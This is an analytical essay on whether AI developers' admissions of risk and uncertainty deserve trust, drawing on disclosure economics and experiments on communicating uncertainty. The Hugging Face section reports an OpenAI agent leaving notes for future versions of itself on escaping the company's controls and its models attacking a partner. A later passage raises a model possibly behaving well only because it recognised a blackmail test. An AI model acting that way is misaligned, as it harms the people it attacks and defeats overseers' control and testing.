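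Moore points out that well-leading also assumes that the audience already trusts the speaker, but Amodei himself says that AI companies face a crisis of trust. Moore thinks distrust can be useful, because it leads people to scrutinise experts and build safeguards that make the experts behave better. AIDS activists, for example, challenged how researchers ran clinical trials without rejecting medical science. Figdor adds that openness matters most for institutions that nobody defers to automatically, such as newspapers. The New York Times, for instance, now explains why it is not naming a source and how it verifies its war reporting.

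A developer's own word cannot settle whether its secrecy is justified, because a dishonest developer could also say that the public would misunderstand its internal documents. Somebody independent would have to read the documents to find out whether the developer is being honest. Moore notes that most people already rely on such intermediaries, which he calls "trust proxies", including journalists, elected representatives and campaign groups. So even a developer that is right about the public has to be open with somebody independent before others have good reason to accept its secrecy.

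## The argument that admissions serve the company's own interests

Many critics of AI companies care more about what a company gains from an admission than about whether the public understands it. They suspect that a developer warning about its own models is advertising them, lobbying for rules that suit it, or changing the subject. Some of these motives are probably real. But economic theory suggests that even a company that cares only about money will sometimes tell the truth about its faults, so a selfish motive does not make an admission false.

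### What companies might gain from warnings

*You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021) coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and then worries about the consequences. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, was mainly complaining about other critics, and he thought most writing about technology's problems was a good thing. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. Someone who warns that Meta controls minds is therefore repeating the company's own sales pitch.

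An AI developer's admissions can serve as advertising. If a company says that its model might help someone build a weapon, it also tells customers that the model is very capable. But many admissions are useless as advertising, such as an admission that a model miscopies drug doses from handwritten letters. A developer that wanted only publicity would publish the frightening admissions and leave out the embarrassing ones, so outsiders can test whether publicity is the only motive by looking for embarrassing ones.

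David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, thinks the companies want favourable laws. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and other senior officials have repeatedly dismissed calls for AI regulation as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Sacks and another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Safety rules could also favour large companies. If a compulsory test cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

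Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, is more concerned about what the warnings leave out. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports her view that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the environmental effects of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people". The hacking incidents fit her argument less well than her other examples, because the leading companies endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of them. But her general point holds even if every warning is accurate, because a company can draw attention away from one danger by talking truthfully about another.

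The timing of the warnings has added to the suspicion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, it did not invent its warnings for the share sale, though it may have wanted rules that would favour it all along.

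OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it delays products the company wants to sell. The evidence is stronger the more the delay cost the company, but outsiders cannot easily work out that amount.

The technology investor Gavin Baker opposed the regulations that Amodei proposed in September 2026, saying "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". Olson reports that Baker nevertheless thought Amodei was surely sincere, and also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Amodei can be sincere and still stand to benefit. His critics have interests too, since venture capitalists can lose money if new rules make it harder for start-ups to challenge the leading companies. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he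 might profit from them should, by the same reasoning, dismiss Sacks's and Gurley's objections.

### The Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt

Some people thought OpenAI was showing off when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Casey Newton's Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Bluesky user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton had posted about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. The user argued that a private company that depends on investment benefits from seeming to have a secret, immensely powerful model.

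Newton called this "ridiculous". He pointed out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, that it had not noticed for several days, and that law enforcement had become involved. Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But his reply rests on facts about the attack rather than on his opinion of OpenAI, and those facts make it very unlikely that the company staged it.

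He also considered a stronger version of the charge, that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a serious security failure as proof of its models' capability. He doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of having a model that nobody can control. This reply is weaker, because OpenAI chose how to describe the attack after it had happened. The company could emphasise that it had set up a test carelessly, or that its models were skilled enough to break out. It might prefer the second description even if it would much rather have prevented the attack.

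However, describing the models as highly skilled could also work against OpenAI's interests. Its safety policy, the preparedness framework, gives a "critical" rating to any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has promised that if it develops such a model, it will "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The company said that its models had found and exploited an unknown flaw during the attack, and the more it boasted about this, the harder it would be to deny that the promise applied. When Newton asked whether the model had reached the critical level, OpenAI did not respond. Saying yes could have made the model look powerful, but a company that wanted this without having to stop development would have had a reason to keep quiet.

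### Why a selfish company might reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how self-interest could lead a seller to reveal even unflattering information. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, she should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the missing information is very bad. The salesman then does best by telling her everything.

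Economists call this result unravelling. Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its model's score and can prove it. Customers value a model at its score if the developer publishes it, and at the average of all the unpublished scores if the developer doesn't.

| Scores of the silent developers | How customers value a silent developer's model | Who would do better by publishing |
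|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | Developers above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | Developers above 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Developers above 12.5 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Developers above 6.25 |

The reasoning continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Real companies that can see where the reasoning leads will publish immediately instead of going through the rounds one at a time. Smith teaches the same argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, using the example of students who must decide whether to reveal their grades.

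A developer with an embarrassing score of 20 therefore publishes it, because customers would assume something worse if it stayed silent. A developer that cared only about sales would do the same. With complete unravelling, every developer publishes, whether or not it is honest, so customers learn exactly how safe each model is but nothing about its developer's honesty. The critics would be right about the companies' motives, but customers would still have accurate information.

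Milgrom also lets the salesman be vague, as long as what he says is true. A developer could truthfully report that its score is "somewhere above 10". Fully sceptical customers would treat this as a score of 10, since a developer with a much better score would have said so. They would give no credit for a notice that a model "can make mistakes", because the developer of the worst possible model could publish the same notice.

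Unravelling depends on four assumptions: customers can verify the score, publishing it costs nothing, customers know that the developer has a score, and they draw the right conclusion when the developer doesn't publish it. Companies hide plenty of bad news, so at least one of these assumptions often fails.

### When silence pays

Publishing usually costs a developer something. A detailed account of a failure might show competitors how the company trains its models, or help someone sue it. In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the theory. Suppose that cost is equivalent to 10 points. If every developer with a score below some threshold T stays silent, the average silent score is T ÷ 2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 10 = T ÷ 2, and T is 20.

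Developers with scores below 20 now stay silent, and customers value their models at 10. A developer with a score of 18 would lose 10 points by publishing and be left with 8, so it stays silent even though customers undervalue its model. If publishing took away 20 points, every developer with a score below 40 would stay silent.

The cost of publishing also gives developers as a group a reason to prefer secrecy. Customers value the average model at 50 whether or not anyone publishes, because the better developers gain from publishing only what the silent ones lose. But when 80% of developers each spend 10 points to publish, the average developer ends up 8 points worse off. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. That commitment is hard to keep once the firm has a good score to show.

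*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) also reports Verrecchia's result that firms with more precise information disclose more of it, because withholding it harms them more. A developer that has tested a fault thoroughly should therefore be more willing to publish its findings than one with only a rough idea of how serious the fault is.

Smith explains that a firm trying to keep new companies out of its market may hide good news about the market as a whole, because the news would encourage them to enter. By the same reasoning, an established AI developer might be willing to publicise bad news about AI in general, such as that nobody knows how to control it reliably. This gives the regulatory-capture charge some support, but only for warnings about the whole industry, because an admission about one company's product could send its customers to competitors.

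Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that a firm can also benefit from staying silent when customers are unsure whether it has any news. Suppose again that publishing costs nothing, but one developer in four has no score, perhaps because it never ran the test, and cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a bad score can then stay silent, because customers can't distinguish it from the developers without a score.

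On these numbers, developers with scores below about 33 stay silent, so half of all developers publish nothing. Half of these silent developers have no score, and their models would score 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer's model at about 33. A developer hiding a score of 5 gains a lot from this, at the expense of developers that have no score.

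Smith thinks this model fits drug companies, whose trials produce results at times that outsiders cannot predict. It fits AI developers' internal tests for much the same reason. If a model behaves badly in a private test, outsiders may not know that the test took place. The Hugging Face attack was different because the victim had its own evidence, so OpenAI could not expect everyone to keep believing that there was nothing to report.

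Customers may not be suspicious enough of a company's silence, even when they know it has news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

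Even a minority of trusting customers can protect a company that hides bad news. In the earlier example, every developer has a score and can publish it for free. If a quarter of customers value every silent developer's model at 50, as if silence meant nothing, and the rest correctly work out the average silent score, developers below 20 stay silent. Careful customers then value the model of a silent developer with a score of 5 at 10, but trusting customers value it at 50 and rely on it far too much. If half of all customers were this trusting, every developer below about 33 would stay silent.

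The condition about feedback matters for AI because a hospital that buys a model may never find out which test results its developer kept back. Players who repeatedly find out what was withheld can learn to be suspicious of silence, but the hospital has little chance to learn this.

People may also be less suspicious when suspicion would hurt their self-image. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran similar games in which the hidden information sometimes concerned the receivers' self-image. Receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism would have led them to an unwelcome conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical than usual when it would have led to a flattering one. A manager who chose an AI product for her company may have a similar reason to assume that its developer's silence is harmless, although Hagenbach and Saucet did not test this.

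These theories explain why companies hide bad news better than they explain why companies reveal it. Smith says managers often disclose bad news, and cites research finding that the standard models cannot account for how often managers forecast it. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may also fear lawsuits, or want a reputation for being forthcoming so that people believe them later. A company that admits faults for the sake of its reputation is acting in its own interests, but it has to stay honest for this to work.

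### Claims that nobody can check

The statement "We do not understand our model" is harder to verify than a test score. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes, with many possibilities between them. Amodei's 2025 admission was close to cheap talk for most of the public, though less so for interpretability researchers.

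Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can be informative, but that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can convey only rough categories. Suppose a developer wants customers to think its model scores 10 points higher than it does, but not much higher than that, because they would be disappointed. If customers believed exact scores, a developer with a score of 40 would claim 50, so customers cannot take exact scores at face value.

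However, customers can believe two rough descriptions. Developers with scores below 30 call their models "weak", and the others call theirs "good". Customers then estimate that a weak model scores 15 and a good one 65, the averages of the two groups. A developer with a score of 20 wants customers to think its model scores 30. Because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the developer truthfully says "weak".

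The further the developer's interests are from its customers', the more it has to exaggerate and the less its words convey. If it wanted customers to overestimate its model by 25 points or more, even these two categories would fail, and customers would do best to ignore whatever it said. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) calls this a "babbling equilibrium".

Wolitzky adds that a speaker who wants to seem better than she is should be able to "confess" credibly to being the worst type, since nobody would expect her to lie to look worse. This supports the defenders of candour, as long as developers want to seem safe. But if the critics are right, some developers want their models to seem dangerous, because danger suggests power or helps them get the rules they want. Listeners should then doubt their alarming statements most, and would have more reason to believe them if they said a new model was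 rather ordinary.

A developer may want hospitals to think its model is safe and investors to think it is powerful. When it says publicly that it does not understand the model, listeners cannot tell whether the statement goes against its interests unless they know which audience it most wants to impress.

A seller that cares only about making a sale sometimes has no reason to lie. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it can believably say which is better. In his example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer benefits too. Similarly, a developer that charges the same for reading typed and handwritten letters could believably say that its model is better with typed ones. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile. If the developer earned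 slightly more from handwritten letters, that could change what it said.

### How much a motive should count

Economists would call many of these admissions strategic, meaning that the company chose their content, timing or framing to influence the audience. A strategic admission can still be true. OpenAI may have benefited from looking powerful after July 2026, but its models did attack Hugging Face.

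When a listener discovers a motive, she should usually give an admission less weight, rather than conclude that it is false. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's models are dangerously hard to control. The developer then says that they are. She assumes that it would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were not, so she raises her estimate to 82%:

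(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

She then learns that the developer profits from such warnings and would give this one 90% of the time whether or not it was true. The warning is now no evidence either way, so she should return to 60%. She should go lower only if she has reason to think the developer is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. A critic who concludes from the profit motive alone that the danger is probably invented has therefore gone too far.

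A reader can use a developer's motives to better judge what it has left out. If she thinks it publishes admissions that make its models look powerful, she should ask about failures that make them look bad, such as how often the models copy a drug dose incorrectly. If she thinks it wants rules that hold back its competitors, she should ask which risks those rules wouldn't address.

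## Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust in the speaker

The listeners in the earlier examples apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but real audiences do not. Psychologists have run experiments on how people react when a speaker admits uncertainty, mostly using official statistics, climate forecasts and vaccines. Speakers usually lose little or no trust when they say how uncertain a figure is. They lose more when they say only that it is uncertain, though trust falls much more in the figure than in the speaker.

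### A range or a vague caveat

Scientists, journalists and doctors often keep quiet about uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave an official estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Another added a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"). A third instead said there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the number and how trustworthy they found the report's writers.

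Readers who saw no caveat rated their trust in the number at 4.52 on average. The average was 4.31 among those who saw the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but only 3.51 among those who saw the vague sentence. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55 with no caveat, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague sentence.

This reaction is fairly sensible, because the range shows that the figure is probably accurate to within about 5%, while the vague sentence leaves readers to guess how far off it might be. Van der Bles and her colleagues also think it is reasonable for people to trust a number less when they learn it is uncertain, if they had never considered that it might be.

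However, readers paid little attention to how wide the range was. In another experiment, with 877 people, the researchers halved or doubled its width, and changed the vague sentence to say "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. People who got the most uncertain versions did not trust the number measurably less than people who got the least uncertain ones. This is a poor result on Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, because trust barely changed when the estimate became four times less precise. The researchers suspect that readers could not tell whether a range was wide for this kind of statistic.

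Small changes in format mattered more. Another 1,200 people read a news story saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not measurably lower trust in the number. Writing the same information as "±99,000" lowered trust by about half a point, and so did giving the range without the central estimate. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make readers think the number was less certain. A developer that only calls its safety score an estimate therefore probably does not convey uncertainty to most people.

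The fourth experiment tested immigration figures, which are more divisive, on 1,050 people chosen to match the British population. Only the vague sentence lowered trust in the number, and no version lowered trust in the civil servants who produced it. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants less in general, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

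Across the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, which are based on how much people's answers vary. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and its effect on trust in the source (0.03) was indistinguishable from zero. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of the people who saw no caveat trusted the number more than a typical reader of the vague sentence did, and about 58% trusted the source more. Both figures would be 50% if the vague sentence had no effect.

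The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, which had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other readers did. This test was more realistic than the others but easier, because it left out the vague sentence and the readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7. AI companies cannot count on their audience starting with that much trust.

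None of the five experiments found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. For official statistics, though, a defender of candour can say that admitting uncertainty about the numbers lowers trust only a little.

### Uncertain figures in a pandemic

The same group repeated the comparison between March and May 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had given people more to worry about. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw the vague sentence. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read an estimate of daily deaths, either for the past week or for the week ahead.

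| Change on a seven-point scale, compared with no caveat | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague sentence | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21 (may be chance) | −1.01 | +0.03 (may be chance) | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06 (may be chance) | −0.12 |
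| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | +0.11 (may be chance) | −0.36 | No clear change | No clear change |

The range lowered trust by 0.15 points in the 12-country study. A sample of more than 10,000 people can reveal very small effects, so this drop is real but hardly matters. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number more than trust in the people behind it. The range lowered trust in the number noticeably more in South Korea than in any other country, and Kerr and colleagues could not say why.

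The British study is also relevant to AI because many of the things developers admit to being unsure about concern future models. People who saw no caveat, or only a range, thought the forecast of deaths was more uncertain than the estimate of deaths in the past week. They did not trust the forecast or the people who made it any less, which suggests that people forgive experts for not knowing the future.

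Giving a range sometimes lowers trust, however. Kerr and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kreps and Kriner, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports two trials of information about wearing glasses to avoid catching COVID-19. Norwegians found the information less trustworthy when it came with a margin of error and a plain-language description of how certain it was. Among Americans, the drop was much smaller and may have been due to chance. On the whole, a range seems to do little harm to trust in the speaker, but it could still lower trust among some audiences.

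### When nobody can put limits on the uncertainty

All these figures had known limits, but an AI developer often has to make the more awkward admission that it cannot say how wrong it might be. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of admission in a survey of 1,174 American adults.

Participants in the survey read that global warming would raise sea levels by about 4 feet over the next century. Some read only this estimate, some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of all participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, so nobody could measure its full extent.

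Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher with the best and worst cases than with the 4-foot estimate alone. When the storm statement followed the best and worst cases, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the estimate alone. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust. A developer that describes a possible catastrophe without saying what it thinks is likely, or what would happen if things went well, should not expect this openness to raise trust much.

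Both figures are imprecise. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The paper says only that the storm statement eliminated the gain in trust, which is safer than concluding that it made scientists less trusted than before.

The storm statement also combined an admission of ignorance with a frightening picture. Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, quotes it as describing surges of up to 20 feet that would suddenly flood cities. Some people may have reacted to that picture, and the researchers suspected that it drew attention to the worst case. Giesbrecht adds that the statement made no difference to people who had seen only the 4-foot estimate or only the worst case. So the experiment does not show that people always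 punish a speaker for saying "we cannot know". They may have disliked being given limits for a prediction and then being told that those limits did not cover everything.

Lauren Howe, the study's lead author, suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable limits and avoid overwhelming the public with the rest. This advice could be dangerous for an AI developer. Anthropic could have reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in its test, with a narrow margin of error around zero. The more important uncertainty was whether Claude behaved well because it recognised the test, which a margin of error would not measure. Reporting only the uncertainty that can be expressed as a range might keep people's trust, but it would lead them to trust the test too much.

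### Gaps in knowledge and disagreement among experts

Experiments have tested such different admissions that it makes little sense to ask whether uncertainty in general lowers trust. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examines 48 experiments and divides the uncertainty in them into four kinds.

| Kind of uncertainty | Meaning | How an AI developer might express it |
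|---|---|---|
| Technical | Measured error | "The model gets 3% to 7% of handwritten doses wrong." |
| Deficient | A gap in knowledge | "We do not know why it misreads handwriting." |
| Scientific | The tentativeness of all science | "Later research may overturn our findings." |
| Consensus | Disagreement among experts | "Researchers disagree about whether our test proves anything." |

Technical uncertainty had either good effects or none. Disagreement among experts never had a good effect and caused most of the harmful ones. The few others must therefore have come from gaps in knowledge or from reminders that science is tentative. The claim about technical uncertainty now looks slightly too favourable, because the 12-country study later found a small loss of trust in the number.

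"We do not understand how our own AI creations work" is an admission of a gap in knowledge, and the evidence on how such admissions affect trust is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a speaker less for saying "We are not exactly sure how effective" a flu vaccine would be. In another they cite, people trusted the source of a British economic estimate just as much after reading that the estimate would probably change. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans, using climate change, genetically modified food and dangerous machinery, and usually found no significant effect. Admitting ignorance can therefore lower trust in a speaker, but there is little sign that it usually does so by much.

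Disagreement among experts lowers trust more than shared uncertainty does, because listeners cannot tell which expert to believe. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review by the Cambridge group, describes research on how people responded to experts' claims about whether aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. People found the source less credible when half the experts said that studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Amodei's admission was closer to the second case, since he said that nobody in the field understood the models. But AI experts disagree publicly about many other things, including how dangerous the models are, so the public may treat a developer's careful statement of uncertainty as one side of an argument.

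Who raises the uncertainty also seems to matter, though the review reports mixed results. In one study by the communication researcher Jakob Jensen, readers trusted scientists and journalists more when news stories described a study's uncertainty more fully and attributed it to the scientists who had done the work. In another, readers trusted the medical profession more when researchers from outside the study raised the uncertainty. Both results could be right, since a scientist who points out her own study's weaknesses looks honest, and a profession looks more reliable when its members check one another. By the same reasoning, a developer's admission might do more to raise trust in the developer, and an independent researcher's criticism might do more to raise trust in the AI industry, but these studies didn't test that.

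### When people trust the speaker more and the product less

Statisticians do not usually need the public to act on their figures, but health authorities want people to take vaccines, which makes their position more like a developer's. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. The experiments compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with specific messages that described either its good features or its bad ones.

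Telling people specific bad news about a vaccine made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered that trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories, without making people more willing to take the vaccine. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen said that vague messages make people "feel they may be misled".

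There are at least two reasons why openness raised trust here but not in the experiments with statistics. Health authorities that describe a vaccine's drawbacks are speaking against their own interests, but a statistician who prints a range is not. The studies also compared openness with different things. Petersen and colleagues compared it with vague reassurance, which people may find suspicious, while the Cambridge group compared it with an ordinary number that gave readers no reason for suspicion. The experiments cannot show how much each reason contributed.

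The result is good for the authorities' reputation but not necessarily for public health. If the vaccine's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, people who refuse it after hearing an honest description trust it too little. Petersen responds that their hesitancy is "reason-based", so the authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking. The authorities are also better placed to do this because people now trust them more.

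People who already doubt the speaker may respond best to openness. A British trial in April 2021 compared a message written to persuade people to get vaccinated with one that gave a balanced account of the evidence. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people overall trusted the balanced message no less, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. This fits the earlier invented example, in which a doubtful listener had the most to learn from an admission, although the effect in the trial was much smaller.

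But people also respond to uncertainty that the evidence does not support. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its vaccine information to express uncertainty instead of scientific consensus. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study in which this wording affected trust and vaccination behaviour. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, called the CDC's messages "anti-science" and reported that they had a similar effect on people of all political affiliations. A developer that exaggerates how little it knows could likewise make people trust a product less than it deserves, and most of them would have no way to tell.

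### Humble scientists and limited research

Listeners may care less about any single caveat than about whether the speaker seems like someone who admits mistakes. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in five studies with 2,034 people. Intellectual humility means knowing that one's beliefs may be limited or wrong.

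In one experiment, 317 people read about an invented scientist, Susan Moore, who was researching treatments for long COVID. For some readers, a colleague described her as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". For others, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A third group read neither description. On a seven-point scale, readers rated Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 when she was said to admit not knowing, 6.17 when she had neither description and 5.62 when she was said to assert what she knows. The difference between the top two scores may have been due to chance. In a similar experiment about a psychologist, the scores were 6.46, 5.98 and 5.33, in the same order, and all the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

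In both experiments, arrogance lowered trust in the scientist more than humility raised it. People seem to expect scientists to be humble already. They may not expect humility from technology companies, so it could surprise them more but also seem less believable.

Readers rated humble scientists higher for expertise, honesty and concern for others, although the effect on expertise was the smallest. One of the few results in this research based on people's behavior comes from an experiment about a climate scientist. When an article described her as humble, 36% of readers asked for information about switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% when it described her as arrogant.

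In these experiments, however, the writer and an admiring colleague vouched for the scientist's humility, whereas a developer has to express its own. To test humility that scientists express themselves, Koetke and colleagues gave 679 people an interview with a scientist who had studied the benefits of taking a break from social media. The scientist either spoke humbly about herself (for example, by sharing credit and saying how she had changed her mind), described the limits of her methods, described the limits of her results, or did none of these.

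| | Trust in the scientist (out of 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| No humility expressed | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

None of the approaches clearly raised trust in the scientist, perhaps because trust was already so high. Describing the limits of the methods or results lowered belief in the research, but expressing personal humility did not. Customers need to know a product's limits, though a company that wanted only to look good might conclude from these results that its chief executive should talk humbly about the company and say little about the product's faults. Someone who believes a finding less after hearing about its weaknesses is better informed about whether to take a break from social media, which they would not be after hearing only that the scientist shares credit.

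### From statisticians to AI developers

The safest lesson for developers is to state uncertainty in numbers where they can. Suppose the developer in the hospital example tests its model on 400 handwritten letters and finds 20 wrong doses. The error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. The developer could then tell the hospital to expect between 6 and 14 wrong doses a week from its 200 handwritten letters. The experiments suggest that this would reduce trust in the figure less than a vague notice about mistakes.

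A developer who says "We do not know how it works" is not giving a numerical range, and cannot honestly give one for questions such as what the model will do in a situation nobody has tested. Inventing a range because ranges sound more trustworthy would mean claiming knowledge the developer does not have, and readers who barely notice how wide a range is would be unlikely to catch it.

These experiments also do not capture a difference in responsibility. A statistician who is unsure how many people are unemployed did not cause the unemployment, whereas an AI developer built the system they are unsure about. A listener could reasonably think that the statistician is honest and the developer is reckless, even if both used the same words.

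Most of these studies also don't involve a speaker with something to sell. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites research in which people asked to explain experts' uncertainty about a risk most often blamed the experts' self-interest or incompetence. If people suspect the motives of ordinary experts, they are likely to suspect a company's too. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a paper on personalised nutrition, cites interviews and similar research suggesting that where trust is already low, admitting uncertainty can look like avoiding accountability. It also cites evidence that people distrust claims of absolute safety even more. People may therefore dislike whatever a distrusted developer says, but denying the uncertainty is probably the worst choice.

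The measurements also have weaknesses. Most participants rated how trustworthy a number or person seemed, with nothing to lose if they were wrong, so Jacovi and Miller would not count their answers as trust. A hospital manager might rate a developer 6 out of 7 for honesty and still refuse to use its model for prescribing. Researchers also do not agree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 68 different measures, so when two studies get different results, it is hard to tell whether people responded differently or the studies only used different questionnaires.

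Finally, nearly all these participants read one message once, whereas customers hear from a developer for years and find out whether it was right. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, warn that the long-term effects of admitting uncertainty may differ from the immediate ones. They also advise communicators to emphasise positive aspects of uncertainty whenever possible, such as growing evidence. A developer following that advice could easily end up presenting its uncertainty as a selling point instead of explaining it.

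According to Kerr and colleagues, Batteux and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in which they told people how effective a COVID-19 vaccine was, using either a single figure or a range. At first, the format made no difference to trust. After the researchers presented new evidence that conflicted with the original estimate, people who had seen the single figure trusted the communicator less than people who had seen the range. Research on intelligence forecasts similarly found that decision-makers, looking back, put less blame on forecasters who had given a range.

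An admission of uncertainty may therefore have little visible benefit until something goes wrong, when it helps protect trust in the speaker. That is encouraging for AI developers, whose knowledge changes quickly. But Kerr and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether it still protects trust if the true value falls outside the stated range. If the hospital expected at most 14 wrong doses a week and found 30, it might decide that the developer had been careless or dishonest, and the developer would have to answer for a failure.

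## Whether admitting fault repairs trust

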